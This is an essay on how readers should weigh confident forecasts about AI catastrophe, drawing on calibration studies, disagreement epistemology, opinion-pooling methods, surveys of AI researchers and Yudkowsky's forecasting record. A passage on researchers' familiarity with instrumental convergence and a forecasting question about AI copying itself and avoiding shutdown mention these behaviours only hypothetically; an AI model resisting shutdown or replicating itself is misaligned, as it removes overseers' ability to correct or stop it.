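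Some of the experts did better than others. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes Tetlock's contrast between "foxes", who had modest but real insight into the future, and "hedgehogs", whose opinion of their own abilities did not match reality. Formal statistical models beat both groups. The names come from an old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. A reader should therefore be somewhat more suspicious of certainty that comes from one big theory than from many separate observations.

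Moore and colleagues, including Tetlock, later studied forecasters in far better conditions. A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. The agency tried to choose difficult questions and rejected any about events it thought had a less than 10% or more than 90% chance of happening. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average. The volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time and regularly saw their Brier scores.

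These forecasters were very well calibrated overall. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The data exclude the superforecasters, the most accurate participants, who would presumably have done better. In the final week of a question, the volunteers' average Brier score was 0.14, close to the meteorologists' 0.13, though by then many of the questions must have been nearly settled.

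The exception was at the top of the scale. Volunteers were absolutely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Forecasts above 95% were no more accurate than those between 86% and 95%, and the extreme ones did especially badly when volunteers made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare volunteers who made extreme forecasts to a baseball player who swings for a home run and risks striking out.

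The Brier score may have done little to discourage claims of certainty. Someone who always claims certainty and is right 84% of the time averages 0.16, and would average 0.134 by saying 84% each time (lower is better). Under the logarithmic score, their first mistake would have brought an infinite penalty that no later forecasts could offset.

The researchers also gave some randomly chosen volunteers an hour of training that taught them to ask how often similar events had happened and warned them about overconfidence. Some volunteers worked in online teams of about fifteen. Those who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, and those with both a team and training by 0.7. The training worked throughout the year, so a habit of checking past cases may be a better sign of sound confidence than years spent on a subject.

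Volunteers who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not much better calibrated or more accurate. They also tended to think they knew less than the others did, even though they overestimated their chances of being right. Moore and Healy explain in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers use "overconfidence" for three things: overestimating your own performance, thinking you are better than other people, and being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. On difficult tasks, people often overestimate their performance without thinking they are better than others. An author can therefore be modest about their abilities and still put far too high a probability on a claim.

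### What makes the difference

| Who | How sure they were | How often they were right | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitnesses who picked the suspect from a fair lineup (Wixted and Wells) | 90–100% | 97% | 33 to 1 |
| Tournament volunteers (Moore and colleagues) | 95% | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Tournament volunteers (Moore and colleagues) | 100% | 84% | 5 to 1 |
| Tetlock's experts | "sure things" | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |

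The odds equal the likelihood ratio only in the first row, where the claims started at even odds. Many of the events that Tetlock's experts called sure things must have looked likely to everyone. If a well-informed person would have given those events a 60% chance, the experts' certainty multiplied the odds by only 1.8, which would move a reader from 10% to 17%.

Fast feedback is the usual explanation for weather forecasters' good calibration. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that it helped their volunteers too, but their data are inconclusive. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience did no better than those with one.

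Experience alone doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence in other professions either. *Insightful or wishful* (2010) found that lawyers were overconfident in predicting the results of their own cases, and that those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Asking them to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals didn't help. Lawyers do find out how their cases end, but slowly, and after months of arguing for one side. *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (2010) found that stock market forecasters lost some confidence after a failure but gained as much after a success. They stayed overconfident, and those with more market experience were more overconfident.

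Eyewitnesses may have learned what a reliable memory feels like from everyday life, even though hardly anyone has practised picking culprits out of lineups. They have recognised faces all their lives, and when they greet the wrong person, they usually find out within seconds. This would also fit Wixted and Mickes's finding that when distance makes the view poor, witnesses demand a stronger feeling of recognition before they say they are sure.

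People forecasting the distant future have no such practice, because it takes so long to find out whether they were right that hardly anyone gets a second try. To study long-range forecasts, *Long range subjective probability* had to go back to questions that Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could fully score until 2022. Its researchers chose topics that change slowly and have a known history, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

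Superintelligence has no such history, and a claim about what it would do to humanity is closer to the questions Tetlock's experts faced than to a forecast of tomorrow's rain. This applies equally to Yudkowsky, who treats disaster as close to a sure thing, and to LeCun, who gives it little or no chance. The experts' error rates show that intelligent people who know a subject well can be wrong quite often when they call something certain or impossible. But those rates are averages over thousands of questions, many of them uncontroversial, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Yudkowsky has a 27% chance of being wrong and LeCun a 15% chance.

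### Which confident people get heard

Tetlock approached his experts himself and scored every prediction they made. But readers usually hear of authors because they wrote a striking book or were famously right about something, so the confident people readers know of aren't a random sample.

Suppose a thousand people have studied a question. Thirty are certain of the answer, and ten of those thirty have good grounds. If those who are certain are ten times as likely as the rest to get a book contract, they will be heavily overrepresented among authors, which will mislead anyone who judges expert opinion by counting books. But a third of the authors who are certain will still have good grounds, so this selection effect alone doesn't change how much weight one author's certainty deserves.

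Selecting people for past success is more harmful. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose a market crashes one year in ten and has ninety careful forecasters and ten reckless ones. Each careful forecaster has a 10% chance of predicting a crash when one is coming, while each reckless forecaster predicts a crash in half of all years, whatever the evidence. When a crash comes, about nine careful forecasters and five reckless ones will have predicted it. More than a third of the forecasters credited with predicting the crash will therefore be reckless, although only a tenth of all forecasters are.

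Denrell and Fang derived the result from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they used three years of the newspaper's quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation. The forecasters who had succeeded by going against general opinion performed worst over the long term. Denrell (2013) writes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people saw them as sages, though their forecasts were wrong more often than not. Those who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall.

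NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. They see a small rise in prices and forecast a boom. Since extreme events are rare, most such forecasts fail, but the ones that come true attract attention.

The reader therefore has to know what else the author predicted, but this doesn't mean that a successful bold prediction should count against the author's next claim. Aaronson decided to update because Yudkowsky and Soares had seen further ahead than he had. How much their foresight should change anyone's mind depends on their wrong predictions as well as their right ones, and the same is true of anyone who was right about AI when most people were wrong.

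Consensus forecasts are also easier to get right for inflation, because forecasters have decades of data and inflation usually changes little from one quarter to the next. Staying close to the consensus may help less on questions without such data.

Competition also gives people a reason to sound surer than they are. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each was paired with a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but those with competitors were more overconfident.

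Two press accounts describe an experiment of this kind by Moore. According to *Convince with Confidence*, volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could see how confident four advisers were before buying advice from one of them. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reports that the more confident advisers sold more from the start, so the advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or decline advice from a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

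Authors compete for readers in much the same way. In his 1968 best seller *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich insisted that it was too late to prevent hundreds of millions of people from starving to death within a decade. Famine on that scale never came. A less confident book might have been closer to the truth but would probably have sold fewer copies. Moore and colleagues suggest that their volunteers did well partly because they had less to gain from bold claims than experts who appear in the media and sell books.

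These incentives don't show that any particular author is exaggerating. Soares and Yudkowsky argued that AI was extremely dangerous long before that view had a large audience. Confident reassurance also has an audience, including companies and investors who would like to hear that there is nothing to worry about.

### Why listeners trust confident people

The advisers in these experiments gained customers by sounding sure, and juries also reward confidence. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, published in 2026, describes an experiment in which Cutler, Penrod and Stuve looked at ten factors known to affect how accurately witnesses identify people. Only the witness's confidence consistently influenced mock jurors' judgments of the witness's accuracy and the defendant's guilt.

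Trusting a confident speaker is reasonable if you know nothing else about them. In most everyday situations, people who say they are sure, for example about where they left their keys, are right more often than people who say they think so. Listeners can also change their minds when they learn more. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when a confident witness makes a mistake in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*.

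In their second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses, one confident and one unsure, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more believable. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more believable, The Psychologist reports.

Both witnesses had made the same mistake, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the reversal. The unsure witness had at least given some warning, but the confident one had shown that their certainty didn't mean much, which cast doubt on their account of the accident. In a follow-up paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

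This is close to how a reader should reason by Bayes' theorem. If an author has said 99% about several things and been wrong about one, the reader should become much more doubtful that the author's 99% means what a careful person's would. The same error at 60% should hardly change the reader's opinion of the author.

But listeners can only do this if they find out about the errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to reconcile evidence that confidence persuades with evidence that it backfires. In their first study, accurate advisers gained by showing confidence, while confident but inaccurate advisers had little credibility. *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, which reports closely related work, adds that inaccurate advisers were more credible when they expressed less confidence.

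Sah and colleagues found that participants went back to trusting the more confident adviser when feedback on the advisers' accuracy was unavailable, or took some trouble or expense to get. An overconfident adviser could then keep the influence that an accurate one would have earned.

Nobody can check a claim about superintelligence in advance, and finding an author's errors on other subjects may take hours. These experiments suggest that most readers won't look for those errors and will trust a confident author more than the record of such forecasts justifies, whether the author expects disaster or is sure that nothing will go wrong.

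## A few certain experts against an unsure majority

A reader who gives weight to Yudkowsky's certainty also has to give some to the doubts of the many more people who know the subject and are less sure. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people disagree and each has good reason to think the other just as competent. Philosophers don't agree on what the two should do, but their reasons help with the harder case.

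### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a dinner bill equally, with a 20% tip. Clara works out in her head that each owes $43, while Dana gets $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks Clara should now find $45 about as likely as $43.

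Clara and Dana are epistemic peers, meaning that they are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. Christensen and the philosopher Adam Elga defend the equal-weight view, which is that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Christensen bases this on a principle he calls Independence, under which Clara mustn't rely on the disputed calculation when she decides how far to trust Dana's answer. If she says "It's $43, so Dana must have slipped", she has assumed what she needed to show. Before the bill came, she would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be wrong. She also knew that her own answer would look right to her, so she gains no new reason to favour it when it does.

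Defenders of the steadfast view think people may often keep their beliefs in such cases. Peter van Inwagen argues that equally qualified philosophers reject each other's theses all the time, and that somebody must be allowed to hold one anyway. Richard Foley argues that when a person I know little about contradicts me, the conflict undermines my reason to trust that person. Christensen replies with an example of two watches of the same make and age. If mine shows 4:10 and my friend's shows 4:20, hers may be fast or mine may be slow, and wearing mine gives me no reason to favor it. A general policy of steadfastness would also let a non-expert dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they had all got the answer wrong.

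Thomas Kelly, who defended a steadfast position in 2005, later proposed the total evidence view, according to which belief should depend on both the original evidence and who believes what. He objects that under the equal-weight view, opinions outweigh the evidence behind them. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they end up at 0.8, and Kelly doubts that this makes their belief rational. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, agrees that 0.8 is a bad result. He answers that the equal-weight view covers only how people should respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't correct their earlier mistakes. Kelly's view is hard to apply because it requires the person who judged the evidence correctly to move less than the person who misjudged it,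 and both think they judged it correctly.

The equal-weight view also has trouble with itself, because excellent philosophers reject it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen says that he is significantly less confident in it than he would be if they all agreed. He suspects, though, that he is still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". (Conciliationism is the family of views to which equal weight belongs.)

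### The diner who has checked

The case changes if Clara works out the answer on paper, checks it, and then recalculates it several ways on a reliable calculator. She gets $43 every time and is extremely sure. Dana, who seems to have been just as careful, says the answer is $45. Many people feel that Clara should hardly change her mind, and Christensen largely agrees. Extreme confidence therefore seems to entitle a person to ignore a peer after all.

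Christensen explains the case differently. Two people who check this carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, or is drunk and only pretending to check. Clara can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for Dana. Suppose one careful check in a million goes wrong, and one diner in ten thousand is joking or pretending to check. Clara, who knows she did neither, should think it about a hundred times more likely that the fault is Dana's. But a third friend, who watched them both and can't tell whether either was joking or pretending, should think the two answers equally likely.

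So Clara's certainty can be reasonable without giving anyone else at the table a reason to side with her. A reader of Yudkowsky's book is in the third friend's position. Yudkowsky may know how carefully he has checked his reasoning, but the reader knows only that he is very sure and that other people who have worked on the problem for years are not.

Yudkowsky and LeCun can't fully claim Clara's excuse for themselves either. The excuse works because her method rules out ordinary slips and leaves only bizarre explanations. In an argument about superintelligence, a false premise or a poor guess about unknowns is an ordinary mistake, and neither man can rule it out by remembering that he was sober and sincere.

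High confidence alone doesn't protect a belief against disagreement, as Christensen shows with a lottery of a million tickets. Each ticket carries three numbers, and their sum is the entry. I add up the numbers on my friend's ticket, see that the sum doesn't match the winning entry, and am 99.9999% sure that she lost. Then she adds them up and says that she won. We each get one sum in a hundred wrong. Either she won, which had a one in a million chance, and I made a mistake, or she lost, made a mistake and happened to land on the winning number, which also has a chance of about one in a million. The two explanations are about equally likely, so my confidence that she lost should drop from 99.9999% to roughly 50%.

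### A reader who is nobody's peer

Most readers of the book know far less about AI than Yudkowsky or Christiano. If they can still judge some of the evidence, Christensen agrees with Kelly that their own reading should count as well as the experts'. Suppose a third party sees that the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and knows that one expert assigns 0.2 and an equally good one assigns 0.8. She should end up below 0.5, because her own reading adds weight to the lower number.

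Readers who can't judge the evidence face what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/2-expert problem. He lists five things they can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, credentials and other people's assessments, interests and biases, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. Ordinary people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. With superintelligence, a reader can check only an author's record on other questions.

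Goldman thinks arguments can help even people who can't follow them. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts any in return, a listener has some reason to think the first knows more. He warns that quick, polished replies are weak evidence of expertise, because debaters and witnesses can practise them. A reader can notice whether Yudkowsky and Christiano answer each other's objections, even if they can't tell whose answers are correct.

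Experts' interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Comparing interests doesn't separate the two extremes on AI very well, because LeCun has founded an AI company, and Yudkowsky founded an institute to study the danger and has a book to sell.

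Counting the experts on each side looks like the obvious method, but Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, a thousand followers add nothing. If X already believes a claim, Y's agreement is further evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it, claim true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, claim false)

A blind follower of X is certain to agree with him whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of people who sometimes disagree with X, if they are just as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right. Suppose X's belief has a likelihood ratio of 4, and Y, knowing X's view, would agree 80% of the time if the claim were true and 50% if it were false. The two beliefs together have a ratio of 4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 6.4. If Y had reached the same view independently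 and were as reliable as X, the ratio would have been 16.

Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more of them, because he thinks creationists depend more on a few leaders. Both sides of the AI debate may have this weakness. Many people who expect disaster learned the arguments from Yudkowsky, while many who don't may have absorbed their colleagues' view without examining it. A reader can rarely tell how much either side's views were formed this way. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, doubts that novices can settle whom to trust at all.

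### How many researchers are nearly certain

Lists of famous people's estimates make near-certainty of disaster look common. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) names five experts to show the range: LeCun at 0%, Hinton and Christiano at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. Two of the five are nearly certain. The list also makes Christiano look more pessimistic about extinction than he was in 2023, because his estimate of about 50% also covered futures in which people survive.

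Among AI researchers in general, almost nobody is that sure. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The mean answer was 9% and the median 5%. About one in ten researchers gave at least 25%, 38% gave at least 10%, and 58% gave at least 5%.

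Based on those figures, at most about 4% of researchers could have been nearly certain (95% or higher). If more had been, the average would have been above 9%, even if everyone else had given the lowest answer consistent with the figures. When asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, researchers gave an average of 16%, and their answers varied more. Given the published average and standard deviation for that question, at most 8% could have answered 95% or higher.

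The survey is three years old, a long time in AI, and Christiano, for one, has grown more worried since. Two newer surveys give some idea of researchers' attitudes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) questioned 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, and 3% named existential risk. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone would presumably have mentioned it.

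Even specialists in AI risk are rarely as sure as Yudkowsky. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, many of them leading figures in AI safety, gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Nine of them said 70% or more, and none went above 95%. The question also covered futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence soon, so their estimates could be higher for what would happen if somebody did.

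The numbers are imprecise. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey by Grace and colleagues frames its questions. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower answers after seeing example odds for rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but different wording could easily have lowered their median from 5% to 1%, though it is hard to see how it could have raised it to 99%.

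### Who chooses to enter the field

In Field's survey, participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6, but AI safety researchers averaged 1.6. Although the safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample and most came from a single fellowship, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

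Safety researchers also know the arguments better. About 63% of all participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The people who were least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a sign that clearer communication is needed. Understanding the arguments might make people worried, but worried people might also go and read them.

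Suppose a thousand students read the case for AI doom, and a hundred of them conclude that disaster is more likely than not. Half of that hundred go to work on AI safety, as do 2% of the other nine hundred. The field now has 68 people, and 50 of them, or 74%, think disaster is more likely than not, compared with 10% of all the students. A newcomer who asks these specialists will find a large majority, but only because the students who were convinced were more likely to join the field.

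Career choices also affect the other side, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to spend years making it more capable. Audiences at public talks can be self-selected too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a median risk estimate of about 50% before it began, on a question adapted from one on which AI researchers gave 5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

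Critics have suspected that worried people also inflate the large survey's risk estimates by being more likely to answer it. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. About 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of very capable machines. Among those who had hardly thought about the subject, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was still 5%.

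That last result rules out one kind of bias in the survey, but it also weakens the majority's opinion as evidence. If researchers say 5% before they have thought much about the question, a large number of such answers doesn't show that they have considered Yudkowsky's case and found it weak.

### Combining ten opinions

Suppose a reader knows ten experts. Nine put the chance of disaster at 5%, and one puts it at 99%. The median, the middle value when you line the estimates up in order, is 5%. The average is (9 × 5% + 99%) ÷ 10, or 14.4%. A further method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying all ten odds and taking the tenth root:

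combined odds = ((1/19)⁹ × 99)^(1/10) ≈ 0.11, or about 10%

The reader could also use multiplicative pooling without taking the root, which gives a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, although no expert's estimate is below 5%.

| Method | One expert at 99% | One at 99.99% | One at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 14.4% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10% | 15% | 2.7% |
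| Multiplying the odds | 3 in 10 billion | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 10 quadrillion |

Multiplying gives such a tiny number because it treats the ten opinions as independent, so that each 5% counts as new evidence with odds of 19 to 1 against disaster. That would make sense if nine people had each run a separate experiment. But AI researchers have read many of the same papers, and some have hardly thought about the question, so most of the nine factors of 19 repeat evidence already counted or reflect no evidence.

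The choice of neutral point matters just as much, because the answer changes completely if the reader divides out a starting credence other than 50%, as Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend.

| Where all ten experts started | Combined probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 99% |

If all ten started at 5%, the nine have learned nothing that changed their minds, and the tenth has found evidence that raised the odds by a factor of almost 1,900. A reader who trusts that evidence should also be 99% confident. The same ten numbers can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on how the reader thinks the experts reached them.

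The average is easier to interpret. It is what the reader should believe if she thinks one of the ten has the right credence but has no idea which one. The certain expert gets a tenth of the weight but contributes 9.9 of the 14.4 points. Someone equally certain that AI is safe, at 1%, would lower the average only from 5% to 4.6%. When most people give low probabilities, averaging therefore gives more influence to someone who is sure of disaster than to someone who is sure of safety.

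The methods also differ in how they respond to extreme confidence. When the one expert goes from 99% to 99.99%, the average barely moves, while the geometric mean rises from 10% to 15%. At 99.9999% it would reach 22%. If the expert claimed complete certainty, the geometric mean would be 100% whatever the other nine thought, and a single expert at 0% would bring it down to 0%. The geometric mean therefore suits mainly experts who choose their decimals carefully. Without special knowledge of the ten experts, a sensible estimate lies between the median and the average, which here means 5% to 14%.

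### When the minority should win

Sometimes a minority is right because it knows something the majority doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to detect this without knowing anything about the respondents. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

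They tested it by asking MIT students whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is large and famous, and the students said yes by two to one. According to *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), the students predicted on average that 23% would answer no, and 33% did. That made "no" the surprisingly popular answer, which was also the correct one.

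PsyPost explains why this works. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will guess Philadelphia, so they expect to be outnumbered. People who think it is Philadelphia see no reason why anyone would disagree. For example, yes voters might predict that 15% of people will vote "no", while no voters might predict 39%. With two yes voters for every no voter, the average prediction is 23%. Both groups expect "yes" to win, but a third of people vote "no", which is more than the average prediction.

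Weighting the votes by confidence wouldn't have helped. Even if every student who said no had been 100% sure, "yes" would still have won with twice as many supporters, as long as they were more than 50% sure on average, which people who answer yes generally are. Picking the answer whose supporters are most confident on average can also fail, because someone who has never heard of Harrisburg can feel very sure of Philadelphia. Prelec and colleagues show that the most popular answer and the most confident answer can both be wrong under the same assumptions that make their own method work. MIT News reports that, in their tests, their method made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

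Prelec told Princeton Engineering that, very roughly, "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". Yudkowsky expects to be in the minority, but so does anybody with an eccentric theory. The method selects a minority's answer only if it is more common than the whole group predicted, so knowing that others disagree isn't enough. If one expert in ten says that superintelligence would kill everyone, that answer wins only if the ten predicted on average that fewer than 10% would give it.

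A milder worry about AI might pass the test. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, but many of the researchers in her survey gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance. This is only suggestive, because nobody in the survey predicted the others' answers, and it supports taking the risk seriously rather than being nearly certain of it. The method also can only find an answer that the crowd has enough information to determine, as with the capital of Pennsylvania, which some students knew, and perhaps nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would do.

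Readers can still ask which side better understands the other's reasons. Field's results suggest that many AI researchers haven't studied the arguments for disaster, which is a reason to give their 5% less weight and the specialists' opinions more. But the specialists at the 2026 summit had a median of 25%, far below 99%, even though most of them surely knew Yudkowsky's arguments.

### Whether exchanging arguments closes the gap

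If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, their views should converge once they have. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose team includes Tetlock, tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts whom staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community had recommended. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

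At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. If the groups had treated each other as peers and averaged their estimates, both would have ended at about 12.6%, or at 1.8% using the geometric mean of the odds. Not all of the small change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

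Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it either. One of the best questions they found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would discover that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

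The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

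This came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. If a reader divides out each expert's starting point, much of the difference between 20% and 0.12% disappears. She then has to decide for herself which starting point is better and how far to trust a long argument.

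Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds about AI risk in the coming years. The institute thinks this is probably because people trust their peers' reasoning and expect them to change their minds only for good reasons. That is a sensible way to learn, but it makes the opinions within each group less independent, so the eleven people on each side provide fewer than twenty-two separate judgments.

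## The track records of confident AI forecasters

Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide for people who can't follow the experts' arguments. Nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligences do, so readers have to judge Yudkowsky, LeCun and others by their past predictions on questions whose answers are now known.

A reader can use a track record of this kind mainly to judge how far to trust an author's stated probabilities. Suppose she thinks an author is equally likely to be well calibrated, so that his 90% predictions come true 90% of the time, or overconfident, so that they come true only 60% of the time. A failure is four times as likely if he is overconfident (40% against 10%), while a success is 1.5 times as likely if he is well calibrated. If she hears only about two failures, the chance that he is well calibrated falls from 50% to 6%. If she then learns that he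 made ten such predictions and the other eight came true, it rises to 62%. She therefore needs to see the whole list, or at least know how someone chose the part she has seen.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. He wrote it after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treats human extinction as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought many people were adopting this belief because Yudkowsky held it. He recommends giving Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

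Garfinkel considers two of his examples fairly clear-cut. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected that transformative nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010" and cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this expectation was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

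Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was wrong about the timing, since the technology didn't arrive by 2010, but nobody has found out whether it would have killed everyone. The forecast is therefore better evidence about how he predicts technological progress than about how he judges danger.

A third example comes from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a small team in a basement, with a few deep insights and little computing power, to write a program that would improve itself and take over. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, and modern AI has needed enormous amounts of both. But Hanson also spoke well of CYC, a project to give computers common sense by entering it by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

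In the comments on Garfinkel's post, well-informed people disagree about who won that debate. Christiano thinks progress has been more gradual and more widely spread than Yudkowsky expected, as Hanson predicted, although Hanson's dates looked bad. The pseudonymous writer Gwern favours Yudkowsky, because short, general programs have replaced the many specialised ones Hanson had in mind. A reader who can't tell which of them is right shouldn't give the debate much weight for either side.

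Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the arguments still had important gaps. This counts against Yudkowsky only if the reader agrees that the gaps existed. Another commenter points to Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a measurement happens somewhere. Christiano agrees that Yudkowsky was overconfident about it, but doesn't count it as part of a track record, because nothing has happened since that could show whether Yudkowsky was right.

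### Whether the examples are a fair sample

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start and said that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He explained in a comment after the discussion that he had read old papers and mailing lists and come to think that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then realised that he couldn't show they were representative and didn't want to spend the time on a thorough count. He also conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much people should defer. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards overconfidence.

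Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky was very young when he made the two clear misses and has long since disowned them, and that the 2001 text described its dates as "only a guess". He compared the exercise to criticising somebody's school essays and said he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. If that is true, the examples tell readers very little about Yudkowsky in particular, because the same search would produce similar results for a careful forecaster who had written as much as he has.

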